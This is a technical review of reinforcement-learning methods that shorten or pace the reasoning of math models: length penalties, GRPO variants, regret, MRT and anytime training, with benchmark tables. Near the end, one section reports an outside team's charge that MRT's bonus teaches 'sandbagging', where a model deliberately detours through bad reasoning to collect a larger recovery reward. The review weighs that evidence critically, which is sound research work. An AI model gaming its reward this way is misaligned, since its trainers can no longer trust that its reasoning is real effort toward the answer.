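Qu and colleagues tested a length penalty on DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers had raised its training budget in stages. They trained it further on 919 older AIME problems, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, and sampled 20 answers to each test problem.

| Test | Before this training | Plain outcome reward | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
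| AIME 2024 | 42.8% | 44.5% | 40.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 30.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 77.3% |
| Minerva | 24.6% | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| MATH500 | 85.2% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Average | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% |

The penalty shortened responses but lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points. Training on the same problems without the penalty raised accuracy slightly, so further training alone doesn't explain the drop.

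The accuracy losses in the table aren't necessarily caused by answering too soon. They only roughly increase with difficulty, since accuracy fell more on AMC problems than on the harder 2024 AIME problems. Each AIME score is based on 20 answers to each of that year's 30 problems, so its sampling error is up to about two points. The 2.5-point fall on the 2024 problems could therefore be chance, but the 6.4-point fall on the 2025 problems probably isn't.

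The penalty might have made the model stop too soon, or it might have damaged the reasoning itself. To tell which, researchers could make the penalised model continue reasoning from the end of its finished traces. If its accuracy on AIME 2025 returned to about 36.7% within the original budget, it had been stopping too soon. If accuracy stayed near 30%, extra tokens alone could not fix the problem. The unpenalised model would need the same test as a control, because rechecking an answer can help any model.

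### Stopping with most of the budget unused

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu et al.) gives better evidence of learned early stopping, because its truncation experiments allowed every model 32,768 tokens during testing. The model trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens averaged 2,481 tokens on AIME problems, while the original model averaged 15,956. The model trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens averaged 1,029, and its accuracy was 15.8%, little more than half the original model's.

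The model had learned to give these short answers, stopping with more than nine-tenths of its allowance unused on problems where the original model got more right with longer traces. After training with the 4,096-token limit, it gave about a third fewer correct answers on the AIME but only 7% fewer on the easier MATH500. These results fit Qu and colleagues' prediction well, although this experiment didn't make the models continue either.

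Another test capped reasoning at between 500 and 8,000 tokens. L1-Max, a method that trains a model to stay under a length limit stated in its instructions, did best under the tightest caps but improved little as the caps rose. The version with a target of 4,096 tokens averaged only 1,718 tokens on the AIME, so it seldom used the extra tokens that a higher cap allowed.

The same study found a less harmful way to encourage short answers. Its LASER method sets the training limit at 16,384 tokens and gives a bonus of 0.5 to correct answers that stay under a target length. Longer correct answers get the full reward for correctness but no bonus. With a target of 2,048 tokens, responses averaged 2,895 tokens over four tests and accuracy was 57.1%. Truncation at 8,192 tokens produced almost the same average length, 2,915 tokens, but accuracy was 55.3%. The gap was wider on the AIME, where LASER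 scored 29.2% and truncation 24.8%, though LASER used about 350 more tokens. Treating long correct answers as failures therefore seems to cause some of the loss of accuracy.

A later version, LASER-D, adjusts the target length to each problem's difficulty. It sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many rollouts are correct, and regularly looks for the shortest target that should allow at least one correct answer. For hard problems, the target stayed near the 16,384-token limit throughout training. The best version scored 34.2% on the AIME with 5,750 tokens, more than the original model scored with 15,956.

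Length penalties can instead reduce accuracy most on easy problems. Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty that compares each correct answer's length with the average for the other correct answers to the same problem. At its weakest setting, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 30.2% on AIME but fell from 83.9% to 74.4% on MATH500, which is easier. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found a more extreme case with the same kind of penalty. Their model kept its AIME accuracy at 41.3% but scored only 60.5% on MATH500, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO.

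The invented example can't explain this, because a correct answer to its easy problem is still strongly rewarded. A likely reason is that most rollouts on an easy problem are correct, so they differ mainly in length. The penalty measures length relative to the group, so it keeps favoring shorter answers even after they have become short.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

Some researchers accept that penalised models lose accuracy but blame the way the penalty combines with GRPO. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with six rollouts for one problem. The penalty applies only to correct answers, and the last column uses the advantage formula given earlier.

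| Tokens | Correct? | Reward after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | yes | 0.73 | +1.58 |
| 2,500 | yes | 0.60 | +1.15 |
| 4,000 | yes | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| 2,800 | no | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3,800 | no | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3,200 | no | 0 | −0.85 |

The average reward is 1.53/6, or 0.255. The longest correct answer earns less than that, so GRPO makes it less likely. *DRPO* gives that answer's advantage as −0.17 because it calculates the standard deviation slightly differently.

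This happens only because the group contains shorter correct answers. If the 4,000-token answer were the only correct one and still earned 0.20, the average would be 0.033 and its advantage would be +2.24, the same as without a penalty. The effect therefore doesn't occur on a hard problem with no short solution. The danger is that discouraging the long answer also discourages habits it contains, such as checking a result or starting again, that the model needs on other problems.

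DRPO's remedy compares correct answers only with one another. It gives each correct answer a positive weight proportional to exp((1 − *L*/*C*)/λ), where *L* is the answer's length, *C* is the maximum length and λ controls how strongly the method favours short answers. The weights average 1. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, the three correct answers in the table would have weights of about 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The method reinforces the longest one only weakly, but never treats it as a wrong answer.

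The researchers tested this on three DeepSeek models with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, comparing each method with a version of itself that had no length reward. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO halved the average response length, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, and reduced accuracy by 2.6%. An older penalty shortened responses by only 38%, from 2,975 tokens to 1,841, and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. On GSM8K, DRPO shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356 and reduced accuracy by about 1%.

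Losses were still larger on harder problems with every method, including DRPO. Protecting long correct answers reduces these losses, but doesn't stop the model from shortening reasoning it needs.

### Truncation and the noise it adds

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that even a crude length penalty can work if the rest of the training is right. They gave zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens and investigated why such a limit usually lowers accuracy.

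The first was noise in GRPO's advantages. Before training, the advantages had an average variance of 0.29 under a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 under a limit of 4,000. This noise could favour guessing. For example, if 15 of 16 rollouts on a hard problem ran over the limit and one short guess happened to be right, the guess would get an advantage of +3.87, because GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation.

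The researchers therefore divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of problems instead. If that were 0.4, the guess would have an advantage of +2.3. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME began to recover after about 100 training steps. It ended about 3% higher than with GRPO at a similar response length, but this made up only part of the loss.

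Another problem was GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. The tokens that hit this limit included many rare but useful ones, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The researchers raised the limit so that training could keep making these tokens more likely.

Like the DAPO team, they left out problems on which all 16 rollouts earned the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half the problems had no successful rollout, mainly because every response was too long. Later, all 16 rollouts succeeded on nearly 40% of the problems. Without this filtering, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. With filtering, they first got shorter and then grew again to use more of the limit.

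The paper attributes the short responses to overfitting on easy problems. That explanation is incomplete, because when all 16 answers to a problem are correct, they don't directly change the model. But the experiment shows that a better mix of problems can keep a model's responses from settling at a length far below the training limit.

The complete recipe kept the accuracy of the original models while cutting most of their tokens:

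| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Average tokens on five tests, before | Average tokens on five tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.8% | 34.4% | 10,499 | 2,466 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 55.6% | 7,747 | 2,405 |

Other length penalties, including LASER and L1-Max, gave different balances between length and accuracy when used in the same training recipe, but no penalty improved both at once. The paper concludes that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty.

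The original 7-billion-parameter model and the shortened model are both right about 55% of the time on a single attempt, but their results over repeated attempts suggest that the shortened one succeeds less often on the hardest problems that the original can solve. To solve 25 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, the original model needed 16 attempts per problem, while the shortened model needed 256. The shortened model was still faster, at 85 seconds per problem against 221, because it could run its attempts in parallel. At the models' average lengths, however, its 256 attempts contain about four times as many tokens as the original's 16. A single problem could account for much of the difference in attempts, so the evidence is only suggestive.

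Training a stronger starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, with the same recipe and a limit of 6,000 tokens reduced its AIME accuracy from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers blame the public training data, which they consider too easy for the model. They recovered the lost accuracy by taking the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaling them down and adding them to the original model's weights. The resulting model scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens, compared with 9,899 for the original.

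### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li and colleagues' *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, published in March 2026, puts the blame on adding a length term to the reward. Let *R* be the reward for correctness and *S* a score that is higher for shorter answers. If training uses *R* + λ*S*, the advantage is

*A* = [(*R* − mean(*R*)) + λ(*S* − mean(*S*))] / std(*R* + λ*S*).

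When every rollout is wrong, *R* is the same for all of them, so the first term disappears. λ then cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The penalty therefore affects such a group as strongly as a real difference in correctness would, however small λ is.

The length penalty that Moonshot AI used for its Kimi k1.5 model gives wrong answers a score of 0 in the shorter half of a group's range of lengths, and an increasingly negative score in the longer half. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens. Their length scores are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, which gives advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training would reinforce the wrong 1,000-token answer even though the model has not solved the problem once. Li and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried this penalty.

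Their own method, GR3, multiplies the reward by

1 / (1 + α*L*/*L̄*),

where *L̄* is the average length in the group and α is 0.33. A correct answer of average length earns 0.75, and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so a group of failures produces no pressure to fail faster.

With rewards of 1 and 0, multiplying has the same effect as subtracting only from correct answers, which the penalty in the DRPO example already did. The protection for long correct answers therefore comes from the mild setting of α. In the DRPO example, GR3 would give the three correct answers rewards of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.70, and the longest would have an advantage of +0.81 instead of −0.18. Li and colleagues chose α with a short trial run, looking for the largest value at which a correct answer of average length would almost never have a negative advantage. An unusually long correct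 answer can still have a negative advantage when most answers in the group are correct.

GR3 also has no fixed penalty per token, because it measures length relative to the group. Suppose that on the invented hard problem, only one rollout in eight makes the full attempt and the others guess immediately. The full attempt is then eight times as long as the average, so a correct answer earns a reward of about 0.27 and the attempt earns 0.16 on average. That is still three times the average reward for a guess.

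The researchers compared GR3 with ordinary GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and also retested the published DLER model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |
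| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 tokens | 35.6%, 3,288 tokens | 93.2%, 1,650 tokens |

GR3 was more accurate than GRPO on all three tests and used fewer tokens, so encouraging brevity doesn't have to reduce accuracy. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, GR3 used about a third fewer tokens but scored slightly lower, at 41.6% compared with 42.4% for GRPO.

In this retest, the DLER model scored below its starting point on both years of the AIME. Sampling error could explain either drop alone, but is less likely to explain both. DLER and GR3 used similar numbers of tokens on MATH500, but GR3 used about two and a half times as many as DLER on the AIME. Some of GR3's advantage on hard problems may therefore come from allowing longer reasoning on them, which Qu and colleagues' argument supports.

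### Stronger penalties and faster losses

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, May 2026) tested two length penalties, each at weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. One was the Kimi k1.5 penalty. The other, from the DAPO recipe, penalizes right and wrong answers alike once they exceed a fixed length. With both, a larger weight made response length and training accuracy fall faster. On competition problems kept out of training, a larger weight also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

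They also tracked the correlation between length and correctness among rollouts for the same problem. It was negative at first, meaning shorter answers were more often right, but moved towards zero as training went on. They interpret a negative correlation as overthinking and a positive one as underthinking.

This is a doubtful way to decide when to stop shortening. Wrong answers are often long because the model hasn't found a solution, and ending them sooner would not make them right. Accuracy was also already falling while the correlation was still approaching zero, so much of the accuracy loss would have occurred by the time the correlation turned positive. The paper itself says that a batch average can't show whether any particular response contains redundant reasoning.

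Their own method uses no length penalty. It reinforces the shortest correct answer in each group a little more than GRPO would. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with a training limit of 8,192 tokens for every method.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9%, 12,354 tokens | 94.8%, 1,602 tokens |
| GRPO | 61.9%, 8,636 tokens | 96.1%, 915 tokens |
| GRPO with fixed-length penalty | 54.8%, 6,674 tokens | 94.5%, 777 tokens |
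| GRPO with Kimi k1.5 penalty | 43.8%, 4,444 tokens | 93.3%, 437 tokens |
| GRPO with extra credit for the shortest correct answer | 67.0%, 6,588 tokens | 95.1%, 612 tokens |

The Kimi penalty lowered scores by 1.5 points on grade-school problems but by 18 points on the AIME. This matches the invented example, where a token penalty that barely affects the easy problem makes the hard one not worth attempting.

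The comparison between the fixed-length penalty and the extra credit is the best evidence that the method of penalising length matters. The two models wrote almost equally long answers on the AIME, yet their accuracy differed by 12 points. Over seven mathematics tests, their answers averaged 4,712 and 4,716 tokens and their accuracy averaged 66.3% and 71.3%, so short answers alone can't explain the gap. One difference is that the fixed-length penalty also rewards a wrong answer for being shorter, while the extra credit goes only to correct answers.

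Even this gentler signal has to be combined with the ordinary reward. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on the extra credit alone, its average accuracy was 68.4%, about the same as before training, compared with 71.3% when they used both.

The losses also depend on the starting model. The Kimi penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy from 41.3% to 46.0%, close to the 47.7% it reached with GRPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 loses more because its reasoning is denser, with fewer unnecessary steps. But the penalty shortened the DeepSeek model's AIME responses by only 21%, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, so its smaller loss may just reflect less shortening.

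### Alternating between limited and longer budgets

Moonshot AI later took another approach for the model introduced in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Published summaries describe a training method called Toggle, which alternates between phases with a limited token budget and phases without one. It is meant to prevent "length-overfitting", in which a model trained on tight budgets can't make good use of a larger one. According to the summaries, Toggle reduced output tokens by 25% to 30% with negligible loss of performance.

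The invented hard problem shows why alternating between token limits could help. Suppose one phase has a limit of 4,000 tokens, the other has a limit of 10,000, and neither penalizes token use within the limit. The full attempt gets no reward in the first phase, because it runs over the limit, and 0.60 in the second, so it averages 0.30 if the phases are equally long. A guess gets 0.05 in both. The full attempt is therefore the better policy overall, even though guessing does better in the 4,000-token phase.

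But the model trains on one phase at a time, not on that average, and a long restricted phase could make full attempts so rare that the next phase has few left to reinforce. The phases must change often enough for the model to keep its ability to explore. A small average loss wouldn't show whether the model had kept that ability, since the Kimi k1.5 penalty also looked nearly harmless on GSM8K. A better test would be to give the model a large token budget on hard problems and compare it with a copy trained without the restricted phases.

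## Rewarding progress at each stage of the reasoning

A training schedule that alternates between two token limits still ties the model to those limits. Qu and colleagues have the broader aim of training a "budget-agnostic" model, which does well under any budget large enough for the problem without being told the budget. It should answer easy problems quickly, and on hard ones its chance of success should keep rising as it writes.

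An outcome reward can't directly teach a model to make progress at each stage of its reasoning, because it gives no credit to an attempt that was heading towards the correct answer when it ran out of tokens. The remedy is to reward each stage for how much it improves the answer the model could give at that point.

### Episodes and cumulative regret

Qu and colleagues cut a trace at phrases such as "Wait" and treat each stretch between cuts, which they call an episode, as one attempt or step. The model's accuracy when forced to answer at the end of an episode estimates the value of the unfinished trace to the user if the model had to stop there.

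Write *J*ⱼ for forced-answer accuracy after *j* episodes, and *J*\*ⱼ for the accuracy of the best policy that training could produce from the same base model, given the same number of episodes. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall, averaged over traces:

regret = Σⱼ (*J*\*ⱼ − *J*ⱼ), for *j* = 0 to *k* − 1.

Nobody knows the best attainable policy. To measure regret, the researchers therefore compare the model with an imaginary policy that is right from the start, so *J*\*ⱼ is always 1. Here are two invented traces:

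| Episodes completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trace | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Slow trace | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 3.35 |

Both traces end with an 85% chance of a correct answer, so they earn the same outcome reward on average. The slow trace has about twice the regret, because a user who interrupted it before the last episode would usually get a wrong answer.

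The estimate depends on how many tokens the model can use for its forced answer. In their analysis of a DeepSeek model, Qu and colleagues told the model that time was up, started a step-by-step explanation for it to continue, and allowed up to 4,096 more tokens. In one example, the model had to find the probability that *x* > 2*y* at a random point in a rectangle. It had only set up the integral when they stopped the trace, but it then evaluated the integral in its "answer" and correctly gave 502/2009. With a limit of a few tokens, the same unfinished trace might have scored zero.

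### Long traces that stop improving

That analysis used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The model wrote four traces, each limited to 8,192 tokens, for each of 40 medium-difficulty problems from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH and 30 AIME problems. The researchers forced it to give eight answers after every fifth episode on Omni-MATH and after every third on the AIME.

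Accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 episodes, but in traces with 41 to 45 episodes it stopped rising consistently and sometimes fell. On the harder problems, taking a majority vote over answers the model was forced to give at an earlier point often did better than continuing to reason with the same amount of computation. The model could in principle have taken such a vote within its own trace, since this requires no new knowledge.

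The flat curve is weaker evidence than the vote. A model usually stops once it settles on an answer, so traces with more than 40 episodes come mostly from attempts in which it had not yet settled on one. The vote uses the same traces, so this selection can't explain its advantage. A related model that answers directly also did better than long traces, but that comparison counted a problem as solved if any of up to 32 direct answers was right, and identifying the right one requires the answer key.

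Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think*, found a similar pattern on all 4,428 Omni-MATH questions. They stopped two 1.5-billion-parameter models after each episode of reasoning, up to 30 episodes. Accuracy peaked at around 16 to 20 episodes and then declined, though the hardest questions tended to benefit from longer reasoning.

### Why total progress ignores speed

Because the best policy is unknown, a training program can't minimize regret against it directly. Qu and colleagues use progress instead, the change in forced-answer accuracy brought about by one episode:

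*p*ⱼ = *J*ⱼ − *J*ⱼ₋₁.

They describe progress as a change in the chance of eventual success, but they measure the chance that an immediate answer is right. If they used an exact forecast of eventual success instead, the expected progress in every episode would be zero, because such a forecast stays the same on average.

In the fast trace, progress over the four episodes is +0.3, +0.4, 0 and −0.05. In the slow trace, it is 0, 0, 0 and +0.65. Both add up to 0.65 because the intermediate accuracies cancel, leaving the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy. The starting accuracy is the same for every attempt at a problem, so a bonus for total progress would only repeat the outcome reward.

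Regret doesn't have this flaw, because it gives more weight to early progress. For five measuring points and a perfect comparator,

regret = 5(1 − *J*₀) − (4*p*₁ + 3*p*₂ + 2*p*₃ + *p*₄).

A gain in the first episode counts four times as much as the same gain in the last one, because it improves the answer at four of the five points.

The training objective in the paper can still favour the fast trace, because of where its prefixes come from. A prefix is the part of a trace before a given episode. The objective is

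expected outcome reward + α Σⱼ E[*p*ⱼ],

where the previous version of the model writes each prefix and the model in training writes only the next episode. The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The update takes each prefix as given, so it credits an episode only with its own progress. At the start of the problem, the fast trace's first episode earns +0.3 and the slow trace's earns nothing. The fast opening therefore becomes more likely, even though the totals are equal.

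The drawback is that the bonus rewards only immediate progress. The first three episodes of the slow trace may have ruled out bad approaches and made the final jump possible, but they get credit only from the outcome reward. If α were too large, the model could learn to favor quick, small gains over slow exploration, which would be another form of premature commitment.

### The single bonus used in practice

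Qu and colleagues call their method Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, or MRT. "Meta" refers to the aim of teaching the model how to search for an answer to each new problem, using its earlier episodes as experience. The reinforcement learning version gives one bonus per rollout instead of one per episode:

1. The previous version of the model writes part of a trace and stops after a random number of episodes.
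2. The program forces several answers at that point. Their accuracy is *J*.
3. The current model continues from the same point several times and finishes normally. Each final answer earns *r*, which is 1 or 0.
4. The program adds a bonus to each reward and updates the model.

Slides for the team's conference talk, *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), give the bonus for everything written after the prefix as α(*r* − *J*), where *r* is the final-answer reward and *J* is the forced-answer accuracy at the prefix. A correct answer (*r* = 1) earns 0.8α if *J* was 0.2, but only 0.1α if *J* was 0.9.

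In ordinary GRPO, this bonus would have no effect on a group of continuations from one prefix. The adjusted reward is (1 + α)*r* − α*J*, and *J* is the same for the whole group. Subtracting the group's mean removes *J*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α, which leaves the same advantage as the outcome reward alone.

The bonus can therefore matter only if the update departs from this, and the paper describes two ways it might. In its pseudocode, the adjusted reward replaces the advantage, so neither term cancels. In a diagram of the method, the group contains both continuations and forced answers, and the program normalizes rewards across all of them.

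The mixed group in effect tests whether continuing is worthwhile. Suppose half of a large group stops at the prefix and half continues. After two episodes of the fast trace, stopping gives the right answer 90% of the time and continuing 85%, so stopping has an average advantage of +0.08 and continuing −0.08. After three episodes of the slow trace, stopping gives the right answer 20% of the time and continuing 85%, so the average advantages are −0.65 and +0.65. These advantages would strongly encourage a model to continue when it still lacks an answer, and mildly encourage it to stop once accuracy has levelled off. They wouldn't directly reward reaching the answer in fewer episodes.

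A second version of MRT uses supervised fine-tuning. It estimates accuracy at every episode boundary, cuts the trace where accuracy is highest, and trains the model on the shortened trace followed by a correct answer. It would keep all four episodes of the slow trace and, if ties go to the earlier point, the first two of the fast one. This removes reasoning after the peak more directly than the single bonus does.

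### A small gain in accuracy

For the reinforcement learning version, Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models. They trained DeepScaleR on the same AIME problems they used in their length-penalty experiment, and a DeepSeek model on 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before this training | Outcome reward | MRT |
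|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

MRT gained 1.4 points in one case and 2.2 in the other, while outcome-reward training gained 0.5 and 1.1. The paper correctly describes MRT's gain as two to three times as large, but the ratio is large mainly because outcome-reward training gained so little. MRT's lead is only 0.9 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The researchers expected small gains because both starting models had already had extensive reasoning training.

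The MRT paper reports that the improvement over outcome-reward training is statistically significant. However, sampling error on the two AIME tests alone could give the difference in five-test averages a standard error of up to 0.8 points, nearly as large as the improvement itself. The results also vary by test. When training started from DeepScaleR, MRT beat outcome-reward training by 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.4 on AIME 2025, but trailed it by 0.5 on Minerva. MRT did avoid the drop in accuracy that a length penalty caused in the same experiment.

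The gain in token efficiency is larger. To measure it, the researchers sampled several answers per problem, took a majority vote and counted all the tokens. For the same accuracy, MRT needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than outcome-reward training. It needed about five times fewer than the original DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 and four times fewer on MATH500. Responses during training were only slightly shorter than with ordinary GRPO, so some of the efficiency probably came from needing fewer votes.

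Qu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the supervised version of MRT but not with reinforcement learning, because of the cost. They also did not compare MRT with outcome-reward training at equal total computation, although MRT takes more computation to train because of the forced answers.

### Regret at larger budgets

Qu and colleagues tested whether the models were budget-agnostic by measuring regret on AIME 2025 at budgets from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. They normalized regret by dividing it by the budget. Beyond 16,384 tokens, they made the models continue by adding "Wait" up to eight times. MRT had the lowest normalized regret at every budget.

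Normalized regret is an average from the first token onwards, so it can fall even when further reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a model has a normalized regret of 0.70 at 16,384 tokens and its accuracy then stays at 40%. Its average regret over the next 16,384 tokens is 0.60, so its normalized regret at 32,768 tokens is the average of 0.70 and 0.60, or 0.65.

The accuracy curves are more informative. With DeepScaleR as the base model, the MRT model was more accurate before any extension, but all the models responded similarly when their reasoning was extended. Its low regret at large budgets therefore came mostly from its higher initial accuracy. The supervised version, on the 7-billion-parameter model, was more accurate than the other models through six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight.

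It is also unclear how far these budgets exceeded the training limit, which the paper gives as about 16,000 tokens in the main text but 24,576 in its list of reinforcement learning settings. DeepScaleR's earlier training had also ended with a limit of 24,000.

The researchers also used regret to find a possible explanation for DeepScaleR's growing training budget. They compared the model at the end of the 8,000-token stage with the version from the 16,000-token stage. The earlier version had lower regret at nearly all budgets, and similar regret at 16,000 tokens when it was made to continue reasoning. They conclude that starting with a small budget implicitly rewards progress.

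A simpler explanation is that the tight limit shortened traces, so the model reached answers earlier and regret fell. The later version was still more accurate on AIME 2024, so a developer may have to choose between low regret and high final accuracy.

### A re-run and a charge of sandbagging

In April 2026 an outside team tested MRT on three models as a baseline for its own method, using a different set of training problems (Ai, Shan and colleagues, *SHAPE*, 2026). The table shows average accuracy and response length on the same five tests.

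| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

MRT was more accurate than GRPO on only one of the three models, but it used 14% to 24% fewer tokens on all three. These results support the claim about MRT's efficiency better than the claim about its accuracy. Ai and colleagues describe MRT as giving every segment of a trace its own bonus, α(*r* − *J*), where *J* is the accuracy at the segment's start, so this isn't an exact replication. MRT was also a baseline here, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

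Ai and colleagues argue that this bonus encourages "sandbagging", in which a model takes a detour through a bad position to get a larger bonus for recovering. If both invented traces end with a correct answer, the slow one does get a larger total bonus, 3.2α compared with 1.5α for the fast one over its four episodes. But the incentive is weaker than these totals suggest, because each segment's bonus reinforces only that segment's tokens, not the earlier tokens that caused the bad position.

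As evidence, they report that drops in forced-answer accuracy between neighbouring segments became erratic and spiked suddenly late in MRT training, but declined steadily under SHAPE. This shows that reasoning was less steady under MRT, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to create setbacks to gain reward.

SHAPE's bonus for a segment is α(γ*J*ₐ − *J*ᵦ), where *J*ᵦ is the accuracy before the segment and *J*ₐ the accuracy after it. The factor γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. With γ at 0.9 and α left out, the fast trace's episodes score +0.25, +0.31, −0.09 and −0.14. Once accuracy is high, every further episode lowers the total. The fast trace totals 0.34 if it runs to the end, less than the slow trace's 0.51, but it would total 0.56 if it stopped after two episodes.

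This penalty can be too strong. When Ai and colleagues let γ fall as low as 0.7, AIME 2024 responses shrank from 6,164 tokens to 4,580 and performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the model cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

Other successors change how an episode earns credit. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step for the change in forced-answer accuracy. Because most steps were found to change nothing, the method also passes a later gain back to the flat steps before it, at a discount. This helps exploration that improves accuracy only later, but with a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the slow trace's single jump of 0.65 would produce bonuses totalling 1.92. The rule could therefore reward idle steps before a jump, although in the paper's experiments responses became much shorter with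 little or no loss of accuracy.

*Learning to Think* rewards each episode for how much the model would learn from it about the correct answer, without using forced answers. It estimates this from the change in the model's parameters and subtracts a penalty for excessive change. Wang, Qiang and colleagues report about 2% higher accuracy than methods that reward intermediate steps, including MRT, and 1.3 times their efficiency.

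### Training for good answers at any stopping point

A more direct approach is to reward the answers themselves at several stopping points. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, borrow the idea of an "anytime" algorithm, which can give its best answer whenever someone interrupts it and improves that answer if allowed to continue. Their objective is

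Σⱼ *P*ⱼ *J*(*b*ⱼ),

where *J*(*b*ⱼ) is forced-answer accuracy at budget *b*ⱼ and *P*ⱼ is the weight on that budget. If the five points in the invented traces have equal weight, the fast trace scores 0.67 and the slow one 0.33. Each score is 1 minus a fifth of the trace's regret. With a perfect comparator, maximizing average accuracy and minimizing regret are therefore the same goal, and no substitute such as progress is needed.

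The method also credits a token with the rewards at every later stopping point, so an early step that makes a later answer possible shares in the reward for it. This addresses the short-sightedness of MRT's bonus. Qi and colleagues also object that "episode" is an ambiguous unit that a model could learn to exploit, so they use fixed token counts.

In the main experiment, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with stopping points at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each point, they forced the model to give four answers of up to 128 tokens each. They also trained it to write better answers from unfinished reasoning, and reduced noise in the advantages by comparing each trace with its own earlier scores as well as with other traces. All this added less than 10% overhead to training with GRPO.

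| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, rewarding only the full budget | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| New method, more weight on larger budgets | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| New method, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The version with equal weights beat GRPO by 3.0 points on average over all budgets. The method gained 1.9 of those points even when it rewarded only answers at the full budget, so better answer-writing and less noise explain most of the improvement. Rewarding early answers added the other 1.1 points and barely lowered the score at the full budget.

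Qi and colleagues also report reaching 32.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.3% for MRT from the same starting model. But they trained on ten times as many problems, and the 32.7% comes from the version that rewards only the full budget.

Anytime training doesn't penalise token use, so guessing at once has no advantage over a longer attempt that begins with an equally good guess. But it can still favour a shallow method over a deep one. On the invented hard problem, accuracy stays at 5% for 6,000 tokens and reaches 60% at 10,000. With equally weighted budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, the full attempt averages 19%, so a shortcut that is right 25% of the time at every budget would beat it. If the weights are proportional to the budgets, the full attempt averages 30% and beats the shortcut. The weights therefore determine how much the training favours accuracy for users who are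 willing to wait.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) adds a progress reward between stopping points. The reward is positive when more reasoning corrects the answer, negative when it makes a correct answer wrong, and zero when nothing changes. This term therefore doesn't penalize repetition that leaves the answer unchanged.

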